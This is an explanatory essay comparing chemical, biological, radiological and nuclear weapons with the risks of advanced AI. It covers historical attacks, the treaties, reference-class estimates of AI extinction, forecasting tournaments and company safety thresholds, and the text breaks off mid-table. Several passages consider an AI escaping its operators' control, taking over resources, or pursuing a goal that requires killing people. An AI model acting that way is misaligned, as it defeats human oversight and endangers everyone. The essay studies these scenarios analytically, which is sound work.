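# Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a comparison for the risks of advanced AI

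## What CBRN weapons are and how AI came to be compared with them

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons harm people by poison, disease, radiation or a nuclear explosion rather than by bullets or conventional explosives. Diplomats and emergency planners treat the four as one group. In recent years, governments and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to explain the dangers of advanced AI by comparing it to these weapons. "Advanced AI" here means systems, existing or expected, that can do much of the intellectual work people do. Some people who make the comparison mean that AI could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war. Others mean that AI could help somebody make a nerve agent or a pathogen, or that governments should control it roughly as they control uranium. These are different claims, and how well the comparison supports each one depends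 a good deal on which of the four weapons the speaker has in mind, since the four have less in common than the abbreviation suggests.

### The four kinds of weapon

In a survey of AI regulation, the research group Convergence Analysis (2024) defined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards as, respectively, toxic chemicals; toxins and infectious agents; materials that emit ionizing radiation; and materials that can release energy through nuclear fission or fusion. This definition covers factory leaks and reactor accidents as well as attacks. A hazard becomes a weapon when somebody prepares it to hurt people. A chemical weapon poisons its victims. A biological weapon, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes it, releases germs or toxins against people, animals or plants. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.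 Its best-known form is the "dirty bomb", which combines a conventional explosive with radioactive material. A nuclear weapon gets its blast and heat from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei.

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped one nuclear bomb on Hiroshima, a city of 340,000 to 350,000 people. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, the Japanese-American institute that studies the survivors, estimates in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* that 90,000 to 166,000 people died within two to four months, between a quarter and a half of the city. The range is wide because the bombing destroyed military personnel records and killed entire families, leaving nobody to report their deaths, and because nobody knows how many forced labourers were there. The bomb held about 64 kg of uranium, of which about 1 kg underwent fission.

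The ground in Hiroshima is, for practical purposes, no longer dangerous, according to the Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), though many people assume it must be. The bomb went off 600 metres up, most of its material dispersed in the atmosphere, and the radioactivity that its neutrons induced in soil and buildings gave off nearly 80% of its dose within a day. What remains is hard to tell apart from the traces that atmospheric bomb tests left all over the world. The survivors, however, have a raised risk of solid cancers that seems likely to last for life.

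The chemical case is the Tokyo subway attack of 20 March 1995. Five members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo boarded trains on three lines during the morning rush hour, dropped bags of the nerve agent sarin on the floor and punctured them with umbrellas. Thirteen people died, and a 14th victim died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. Figures for the injured vary because they count different things. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives more than 5,800, which is the number of victims who received payments under a relief law. A medical study, *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, cites 6,226 injury reports to the police.

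Aum had land, equipment, a steady income from donations and businesses, and scientists from Japan's top universities. It had already killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994. ABC News reported that the cult killed 27 people in all, some of them by other means, in more than a dozen attacks. That toll is terrible, but small for an organisation with a chemical weapons programme.

The usual modern example of biological weapons is the anthrax letters, which someone mailed in the US soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI, which investigated the letters, calls them the worst biological attacks in US history. Prosecutors were about to charge Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, when he took his own life in 2008, so no court tested the evidence against him.

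The radiological case was an accident. In September 1987 two people looking for scrap in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart a radiotherapy machine that a clinic had left behind when it moved. They broke open a capsule of caesium-137 and sold the remains to a junkyard owner, who noticed that the material glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look, and several families took home fragments the size of rice grains. *Radiation sources*, an account from the International Atomic Energy Agency (the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear technology), reports that four people died and that 249 of the some 112,000 people the authorities checked were contaminated. Workers demolished seven houses and removed 3,500 cubic metres of waste, and the clean-up lasted until March 1988.

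The example here is an accident because no terrorist group is publicly known to have set off a dirty bomb. Such an attack might well kill few people. According to the *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civil reactors and radioactive sources, most of these devices would not release enough radiation to kill anyone, and the explosive itself would do more harm than the radioactive material.

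The casualty figures leave out how hard each weapon is to make and what it does after its release. In rough terms:

| Weapon | Materials | Skill | Persistence | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can produce | A large industrial and scientific programme | Blast and heat are over at once; fallout varies with the height of the explosion | Wind carries fallout |
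| Chemical | Chemicals, some with ordinary industrial uses | Trained chemists, for nerve agents | Short for sarin, which evaporates; longer for oily agents such as VX | Vapour drifts and thins out |
| Biological | Living organisms, which multiply, or toxins | Trained biologists | Varies enormously; anthrax spores can survive for decades in soil | Some diseases pass from person to person |
| Radiological | Sources in common use in medicine and industry | Little, compared with a nuclear device | Years to decades for caesium-137 | Dust, water and people carry it |

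Even the lowest estimate of deaths at Hiroshima is about 4,000 times the combined deaths from the Tokyo attack, the anthrax letters and Goiânia. But one case is a poor guide to the worst that a type of weapon could do, and this matters most for biological weapons. Anthrax does not normally pass between people, but other diseases do, and UNODA warns that an outbreak from a weapon would not stop at national borders. No attack has ever started a pandemic, so the fear of one rests on what natural epidemics have done and on what biologists think someone could achieve by designing a pathogen, whereas the fear of nuclear weapons rests in part on the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

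### "Weapons of mass destruction" and the treaties

The legal practice of grouping these weapons dates from 1948, when the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments defined a category of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) to establish which weapons were not conventional. UNODA's *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) reproduces the definition, which covers atomic bombs, weapons that spread radioactive material, deadly chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the others on the list.

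The last clause left the category open to any new device that destroys on a comparable scale, whatever its mechanism. But the device must be a weapon, and a general-purpose computer program that somebody might misuse does not obviously qualify, however much damage the misuse does.

"Comparable" is also vague, because the weapons on the 1948 list differ so widely. A later United Nations account described radiological weapons as not yet known to exist, so the commission had included a weapon that perhaps nobody had built. The NRC calls the dirty bomb a "weapon of mass disruption" rather than a weapon of mass destruction, because its main objectives are contamination and anxiety, and adds that a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful. A new weapon would need to do very little damage to be "comparable" to the weakest item on the list.

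Three treaties do most of the work of control:

- The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers, obliges every other member to forgo the weapons, and commits all of them to negotiate towards disarmament.
- The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological and toxin weapons; UNODA's *About the Biological Weapons Convention* dates its entry into force to 26 March 1975 and counts 187 member states.
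- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright, requires members to destroy their stocks, and has a permanent organisation of inspectors.

The treaties are as unequal as the weapons. Five states may keep nuclear arms, while no member may keep biological or chemical ones, and the biological convention has no inspectorate. Radiological weapons have no comparable treaty of their own, although states began serious talks about a ban in the late 1960s. "Control AI like a weapon of mass destruction" is therefore an incomplete instruction until the speaker says which weapon. (How each treaty separates permitted work from banned work is a subject in itself.)

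### How AI entered the comparison

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the best-known version of this comparison on 30 May 2023 in a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to give priority to reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign.

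The sentence claims less than its reputation suggests. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, but it does not estimate how likely extinction is, describe how AI would cause it, or propose what to do. It also does not mention biological weapons. "Pandemics" includes natural disease, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, used COVID-19 as his example of a danger the public had overlooked. The press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than the signatories had. Hendrycks also developed the nuclear comparison, saying that people should be having the conversations nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed, and that the world's cooperation against nuclear war showed the level of effort AI would need.

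Others adapted the comparison for their own purposes. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, collected several examples from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, said the risk from AI was "significantly higher" than that from nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA, and Altman suggested one to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Only Musk's remark compares AI with a bomb. The commission supervises power stations, so Altman's suggestion likens AI to a reactor, a useful machine that needs a licence. The IAEA deals with peaceful nuclear technology at least as much as with weapons.

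In Washington, the favourite comparison for AI has been the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. An article published in the second half of 2026 in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine, traces officials' use of the phrase. In its 2024 report to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Wright and Hendrycks drew opposite lessons from the same history, with Wright treating the physicists of the 1940s as people who built the bomb first and Hendrycks treating them as people who worried in time about what they were making.

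Amodei's place in this history is less clear. He signed the 2023 statement, and in June 2026 he published an essay calling for government intervention to stop the release of risky models. The article in War on the Rocks discusses that essay and compares the head of an AI company, who it says decides alone whether to release a model that could eventually harm millions, to the US president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. That comparison is the magazine's own. By the article's account, Amodei is arguing about who should make the decision, and someone could agree with him without thinking that AI is much like a warhead.

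### Four uses of the comparison

When people bring CBRN weapons into an argument about AI they are doing one of four things, sometimes two at once.

People who compare AI to these weapons may want a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases. AI has not yet caused mass deaths, as Klyman and Piliero note, so anybody who wants to argue from a record of catastrophe has to use the record of something else. For example, they might argue that states have had nuclear weapons since 1945 and have used them in war only in August of that year, so humanity can apparently live with a technology that could destroy it. Klyman and Piliero hint at this argument when they credit the world with having prevented the use and spread of the deadliest weapons, though this overstates the record, since nine states now have nuclear weapons. The most disputable part of the argument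 is the assumption that AI belongs in the same set of cases as nuclear weapons.

People who compare AI with CBRN weapons may want a measure of severity. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, singled out certain powerful models for special attention. According to Convergence Analysis, a model qualified if it performed well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose serious risks, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. The order's drafters used CBRN weapons both to illustrate what "serious" meant and to describe one way the harm could come about.

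The second purpose is to name a route to harm. The worry is that AI might help someone make a pathogen or a nerve agent that they could not have made without it. This concern does not require AI itself to resemble a weapon.

Finally, the comparison is used to suggest a model for control, as in Guterres's proposal. States built an institution for one dangerous technology, so they might build a similar one for another. The merits of such a proposal depend on whether AI has an equivalent of the features that made nuclear control possible, such as materials that are scarce and hard to hide, rather than on whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

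Most of the confusion in this debate comes from mixing up two claims, that AI is like a weapon and that AI helps make a weapon. The first is an analogy. It holds only if AI and the weapon share the features on which the conclusion depends, such as being held by a few governments or being something its owner can lock up. Laboratory experiments have little bearing on that. The second is a claim about cause and effect, so it needs evidence of uplift rather than a list of similarities. Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do with textbooks, search engines and colleagues. One way to look for it is to give two groups the same task, let only one of them use the AI, and compare how far each gets.

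Either claim can be true without the other. Laboratory equipment such as a fermenter can help make a biological weapon without being comparable to one. An AI system that escaped its operators' control could itself be dangerous even if it were useless to someone trying to poison people. Writers do mix the two claims, though. The article in War on the Rocks is largely about likeness, but it places the harm to people "downstream", with individuals who use released models for malicious ends, and its first example is biological weapons. The analogy then depends on the causal claim, so any doubts about that claim also apply to the analogy.

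In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) reported on a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency of how AI might affect the making of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. They surveyed specialists on each stage from early research to delivery, and held a workshop with experts from government, universities and industry. They concluded that AI had brought an evolution but not yet a revolution, because these weapons have always depended on physical materials, specialised facilities and human expertise, and many of those obstacles remained. Bajema and Zarka relied on expert judgement rather than measurement because there were few historical cases or solid datasets to work from, and their conclusion, from September 2025, is already old by the standards of AI. They also asked why somebody who wanted such a weapon would turn to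 AI in the first place, a question that better models will not settle, and pointed out that greater capability does not by itself give anyone the intent to use it.

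## What past dangers say about the chance of an AI catastrophe

There have been no AI catastrophes, so anyone who wants a base rate for one has to estimate it from other dangers, such as CBRN weapons. Forecasters call this method reference-class forecasting. They pick past cases that resemble the new one, count how often the outcome happened, and adjust that frequency for how the new case differs.

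### Counting first, adjusting second

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked forecasters how likely a non-engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, teams started from the history of epidemics and most often settled on a chance of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, or between 20% and 24% by 2100. Most forecasters then lowered the number, usually because of modern medicine. The median was about 8% among experts on biological risk and under 4% among "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments. Although both groups could look at the same history, the experts' median was about a third of the historical estimate and the superforecasters' about a sixth.

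The argument for starting with a count of past cases comes from psychology. In a 1993 essay on decisions in organisations, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the "outside view" and argued that it is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of the case, provided people use both with equal skill. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and adjust it. People are also bad at telling very small probabilities apart. They may say "1%" for an unlikely event when the right figure is one in a million, and a count of past cases at least puts their estimate in the right range.

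Every case belongs to many classes. Advanced AI is a new technology, a piece of software, a commercial product, a possible weapon and, if it becomes capable enough, a new kind of intelligent agent. Each of these classes has its own frequency of disaster, and a forecaster cannot determine which to use by arithmetic alone. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible for insurance but not much help here, because the narrowest class, AI systems more capable than people, has no members, and there are half a dozen candidates for the next narrowest.

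### Freitas-Groff's five answers

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried the candidates one after another. His subject was superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across the board, and he wanted a starting estimate of the chance that it causes human extinction. For each class he collected several measures and averaged them, giving less weight to measures that overlapped and more to those he found convincing. He called the result a rough, non-academic exercise that needed many judgement calls. These are his figures for a fifty-year period:

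| Reference class | What he counted | Weighted mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Estimated odds of extinction from asteroids, pathogens, nuclear war and others | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |
| AI systems so far | Reported AI incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Product defects | Serious faults in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 58.5% |
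| Threatening inventions | Inventions that people might have feared would end humanity | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| A more intelligent species | Species that died out after humans or other newly capable animals arrived | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

The highest mean among the classes is more than a thousand times the lowest. Two of the classes, AI incidents and products, can probably be excluded. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that no statistical distribution fitted the few deaths in the record of AI incidents, so extrapolating from them to eight billion deaths is close to meaningless. The highest estimate for products is the share of American car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, and a recall is far less serious than an AI catastrophe.

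Freitas-Groff gave the species class the most weight, and it lies behind a lot of informal worry about AI. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans reached them, which gives a base rate of 50% if humans are the only case. But the other great apes are also clever, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has wiped out a species. The average falls to 6.25% across all eight species of great ape, and to about 0.1% across the roughly 450 species of primate. All three rates are based on the same extinctions and differ only in how many other animals count as intelligent.

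He then had to apply a rate drawn from thousands of years of human history to fifty years of AI. If AI changes the world no faster than a biological species does, the chance of extinction within fifty years is about zero. If the pace of change depends instead on how much computing an intelligent being does, AI could go through the equivalent of human history in that time, and the full rate applies. He weighted the two assumptions equally.

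The estimate also depends on which average the forecaster uses. The ordinary weighted mean across the five classes is 3.75%, while the geometric mean, which is much more sensitive to small values, is 0.03%. Freitas-Groff concluded that a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He also estimated how much of the world's resources AI might come to control, using measures such as the share held by governments and corporations, and got much higher averages of 16% to 26%. His method therefore suggests that an AI takeover that people survive is more likely than extinction.

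He concludes that reference classes offer a non-speculative case for concern about AI. That seems too strong, because the two sides dispute whether the extinctions of large animals, though real, are evidence about software.

### Where the weapons enter

The known extinction threats, the class with the lowest mean, include biological and nuclear weapons. Freitas-Groff took the biological figures from a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that deaths from attacks follow a power law, in which small events are common and huge ones are rare but possible. Extending the curve to eight billion deaths gives a chance of about 1 in 90,000 per terrorist attack and about 1 in 11,500 per wartime attack. With one terrorist attack a year, the chance of extinction from terrorist attacks is 0.056% over fifty years, which is the top of the range for the whole class.

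For nuclear war he used a yearly probability of 1 in 2 million, from a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. That figure covers both extinction and a collapse of civilisation without recovery. Over fifty years it comes to 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000. He left out chemical and radiological weapons, presumably because nobody has a plausible account of how they could kill everyone.

The mean for the class is about a tenth of the bioterrorism figure because the class includes supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and the collapse of the vacuum of space as well as weapons. Someone who thinks AI belongs with weapons but not with supernovae would need a number higher than the mean, though still well under 0.1%. On these estimates, the claim that AI is as likely to cause extinction as nuclear war is fairly reassuring, which is probably not what people who make the comparison intend.

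### Inventions that did not end the world

No invention or known threat has caused human extinction, but the inventions class gives a figure several hundred times higher than the class of known threats because of how the figures are calculated.

Suppose there is some unknown rate at which threatening inventions cause extinction. Before looking at any cases, Freitas-Groff described his uncertainty about that rate with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard choice for somebody who claims to know almost nothing. Its average is 50%. If extinction has followed *k* out of *n* inventions, the updated estimate is

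(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1).

With *k* = 0 this becomes 0.5/(*n* + 1). Seven harmless cases give 0.5/8, or 6.25%. Eighty give 0.5/81, or about 0.6%.

Those are roughly the ends of Freitas-Groff's range, and both come from his reading of Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He picked out the inventions for which he could tell a story that ended in something like extinction, and counted about eighty individually. When he merged inventions that had made earlier ones obsolete, about nine categories remained, which gives 5%. He also guessed that about seven past inventions would have alarmed him at the time, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that have plausible claims of extinction risk attached to them.

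The estimate depends at least as much on the starting distribution as on how the cases are counted. If the starting distribution is Beta(*a*, *b*), then *n* cases without an extinction give an estimate of *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The first row below uses Freitas-Groff's starting distribution, and the other rows apply the same formula to different ones.

| Starting distribution | Estimate with no cases | After 7 cases | After 80 cases |
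|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.25% | 0.62% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.125% | 0.012% |

The largest and smallest results in the last two columns differ by a factor of 900, yet all of them are consistent with a history of no catastrophes. In the first and third rows, the formula divides the initial guess by *n* + 1, so a forecaster who starts at 50% gets an estimate fifty times higher than one who starts at 1%, no matter how many inventions they look at.

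Freitas-Groff more or less agrees with the objection that 50% is an absurd starting point for human extinction. He expects the result to be too high because it ignores everything else people know, including that humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years, and he suggests treating it as an upper bound. But surviving seven threatening inventions does not rule out a substantial risk from each. If each had a 10% chance of ending humanity, people would still survive all seven almost half the time (0.9 to the seventh power is 0.48).

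### Is the record of CBRN weapons a good guide?

Narrowing a list of inventions to weapons that people built to kill on a large scale gives a better comparison for some fears about AI. But there is little historical evidence about this class, and forecasters disagree about what belongs in it.

Williams found that forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether to count only confirmed, successful uses of biological weapons, or also suspected uses, failed attempts and cases where somebody would have used such a weapon but couldn't get one. Most counted only events that met the exact terms of the question, so their base rate was zero for most of the questions about biological attacks. The exception was attacks by states that killed at least a thousand people, for which they could cite Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War. Some forecasters went back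 as far as the siege of Caffa in the fourteenth century.

The main difficulty in estimating the risk of nuclear war from past events is how to account for near misses, which a count of nuclear wars leaves out. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

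To use nuclear near misses as data, a forecaster has to guess how close each one came to war. As an illustration, if ten incidents each had a 10% chance of leading to war, the world had about a 35% chance of getting through all of them. If each had a 1% chance, it had about a 90% chance. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is reasonably consistent with either estimate. Forecasters will prefer the lower estimate of the risk if they think the safeguards worked, and the higher one if they think Petrov was a stroke of luck, but they can't tell from the record alone which is right.

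ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed review of the research, thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, so a near miss for nuclear war should not be counted as a near miss for extinction. He does think it would leave people far less able to deal with the next threat. The review cites a model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills over five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sunlight. Another team expects much less smoke and milder effects. Since there has never been a large nuclear exchange, we can infer almost nothing about how deadly one would be from the fact that humanity has survived so far.

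Survivorship bias also affects the historical record. Humans can only look back on a history in which humans survived, so they would find no past human extinction however great the danger had been. Freitas-Groff considers this a serious problem for natural risks but a smaller one for nuclear and biological weapons, which are too recent for it to have had much effect. The record is still informative about lesser disasters, which would have left plenty of survivors to write about them. According to Williams, nobody even suspects a past biological attack of killing 100,000 people. That absence is evidence that such attacks are hard, or that few people want to carry them out.

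CBRN weapons are a poor match for the most extreme fears about AI because they do not act on their own or search for survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that such a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans, in every environment they live in, and that people would have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it. An accident or an ordinary war is unlikely to do that. An AI system might keep trying to kill everyone if its goal required it, so Freitas-Groff believes that estimates based on known threats are too low for AI. But he also notes that researchers have examined the known threats and found some physical basis for them, while the case for AI risk still rests mostly on argument.

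Intent alone is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members, and it killed 27 people. The worry about AI is therefore about intent, or something that works like intent, combined with abilities that no such group has ever had. The CBRN record contains no case of that combination, so it cannot show how often the combination would occur.

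### Reference-class tennis

Critics of the method say it tends to lead to "reference-class tennis", in which one side cites the megafauna, the other cites the long list of harmless inventions, and the argument ends up resting on intuition, as it would have without the statistics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, also objects to people who announce a reference class as though that settled the matter, in a post titled "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter". Because the method is supposed to work even when its answers feel wrong, its users can dismiss any objection as the intuition the method was meant to correct.

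Freitas-Groff replies to Yudkowsky that a reference class should start the discussion rather than settle it. He finds the "reference class tennis" objection informative but not very damning, because some classes are more plausible than others and a set of estimates shows roughly what range is reasonable. The set also shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low number.

The last of these is the best reply. To put the chance of AI causing extinction at 5%, a person needs something like the species class or a short list of inventions, and a critic can ask why AI resembles those. But a person who puts it at 0.005% is treating AI much like the average of an asteroid, a pathogen and a gamma-ray burst, and must also explain why. The claim about a reasonable range is weaker, because a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 excludes very little besides near-certain extinction, and its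 shape depends on weights that Freitas-Groff chose by intuition.

The method's reputation comes from questions that resolve fairly soon and resemble earlier ones, such as whether a project will finish on time or a government will fall within the year. Neither reply addresses the lack of comparable evidence that it works for events that have never happened.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The tournament offers a different kind of evidence, because its participants could use any reference class they liked, or none. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, gives the definitions. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median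 forecasts for 2100, with the experts in each row drawn from the relevant field:

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Some of these numbers have weak support. The row on pathogens comes from a separate survey that only seven experts on biological risk answered. It included no written arguments because the Forecasting Research Institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas. The experts' figure for nuclear extinction comes from a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

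The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Their median probability of extinction from AI is about 18% of their median probability of an AI catastrophe, compared with about 2% for nuclear weapons. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the gap is large. It suggests that they did not treat AI as one more weapon of mass destruction, because they thought an AI catastrophe was less likely than a nuclear one but more likely to kill everyone.

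The rows are also not independent, because the same imagined deaths could be counted in two of them. Hadshar's list of the ways forecasters thought AI might kill people includes biological and nuclear weapons. Williams suggests that some experts on biological risk may have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen when they gave their estimates.

Four months of argument barely changed the participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of being proved wrong for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. According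 to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risks, which suggests that a general outlook drove some of the answers.

The form of the question may also affect the estimates. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large among experts or superforecasters, and a member of the institute's staff expected it to be smaller. But even a small fraction of that effect would be much larger than the disagreement between the two groups.

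All of these forecasts date from before the release of ChatGPT. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey raised their estimate of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when the institute told them to assume AGI by 2070, and that experts went from 2% to 6%. So the low estimates partly reflected doubt that AGI would arrive by 2070. Both groups underestimated AI progress on at least one milestone. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). That is a reason to distrust the 2022 timelines, but it doesn't show that the forecasters were also wrong about the risk of AI killing people.

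The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Later estimates have not narrowed the gap. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk* surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about the period up to 2045. According to Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 5%, and the superforecasters again gave a lower figure. The 5% figure is for catastrophe, not extinction. For AI, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) of 2,778 people who had published AI research. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome. None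 of the mean estimates for extinction in Freitas-Groff's table reaches 10%. Part of the difference is that the survey included outcomes that people might survive. The rest presumably comes from what these researchers believe about AI itself, since it is hard to derive from the record of past dangers.

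## CBRN harm as the measure of severity in AI laws and company policies

Forecasters disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but companies still have to decide whether to release their models. The large AI companies mostly base this decision on what a model can do. If it could give someone serious help with a chemical or biological weapon, they treat it as too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have put versions of this test into law.

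### From biosafety levels to "strong arguments"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early and influential policy of this kind in September 2023, and modelled it on the four biosafety levels used in American laboratories. At level 1, researchers can work on an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, they work in sealed rooms, often in suits with their own air supply. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) likewise required stricter precautions for more dangerous models. A chess program would be at ASL-1. A model would reach ASL-3 if, among other things, it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. Anthropic describes these as "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain threshold, such as being able to help create dangerous weapons, the company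 would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The analogy to biosafety is loose. Biologists usually know roughly what a microbe does before they decide how to contain it, but developers have to test a new model to find out what it can do, and users may later get it to do more than the testers did. Laboratories also try to keep their microbes contained, whereas companies build models for people to use. In October 2024 Anthropic redefined the ASLs as sets of safeguards; previously the term had also described models. The change made ASLs more like biosafety levels, which apply to laboratories, while biologists sort the microbes themselves into "risk groups".

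Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped the general promise behind this rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace.

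Anthropic still promises to delay development or release if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both promises apply only to what it calls "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model could therefore cross both of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons without triggering either promise, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

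The rewrite also ended the practice of listing required controls for future levels of danger, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid". A developer should instead make a "strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This departs from biosafety, where an inspector can check whether a laboratory has an airlock, because reasonable people can disagree about whether an argument is strong, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company publishes its own arguments in "Risk Reports" every three to six months. It has to get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps govern the company asks for one.

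### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of concern, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". The Google DeepMind wording in this table follows the September 2025 version, which the company has since updated.

| Threshold | Weapons | Assumed attacker | Help that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
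| Anthropic, known weapons | Chemical, biological | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help in getting and using a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections, including filters on requests and answers, and security for the weights |
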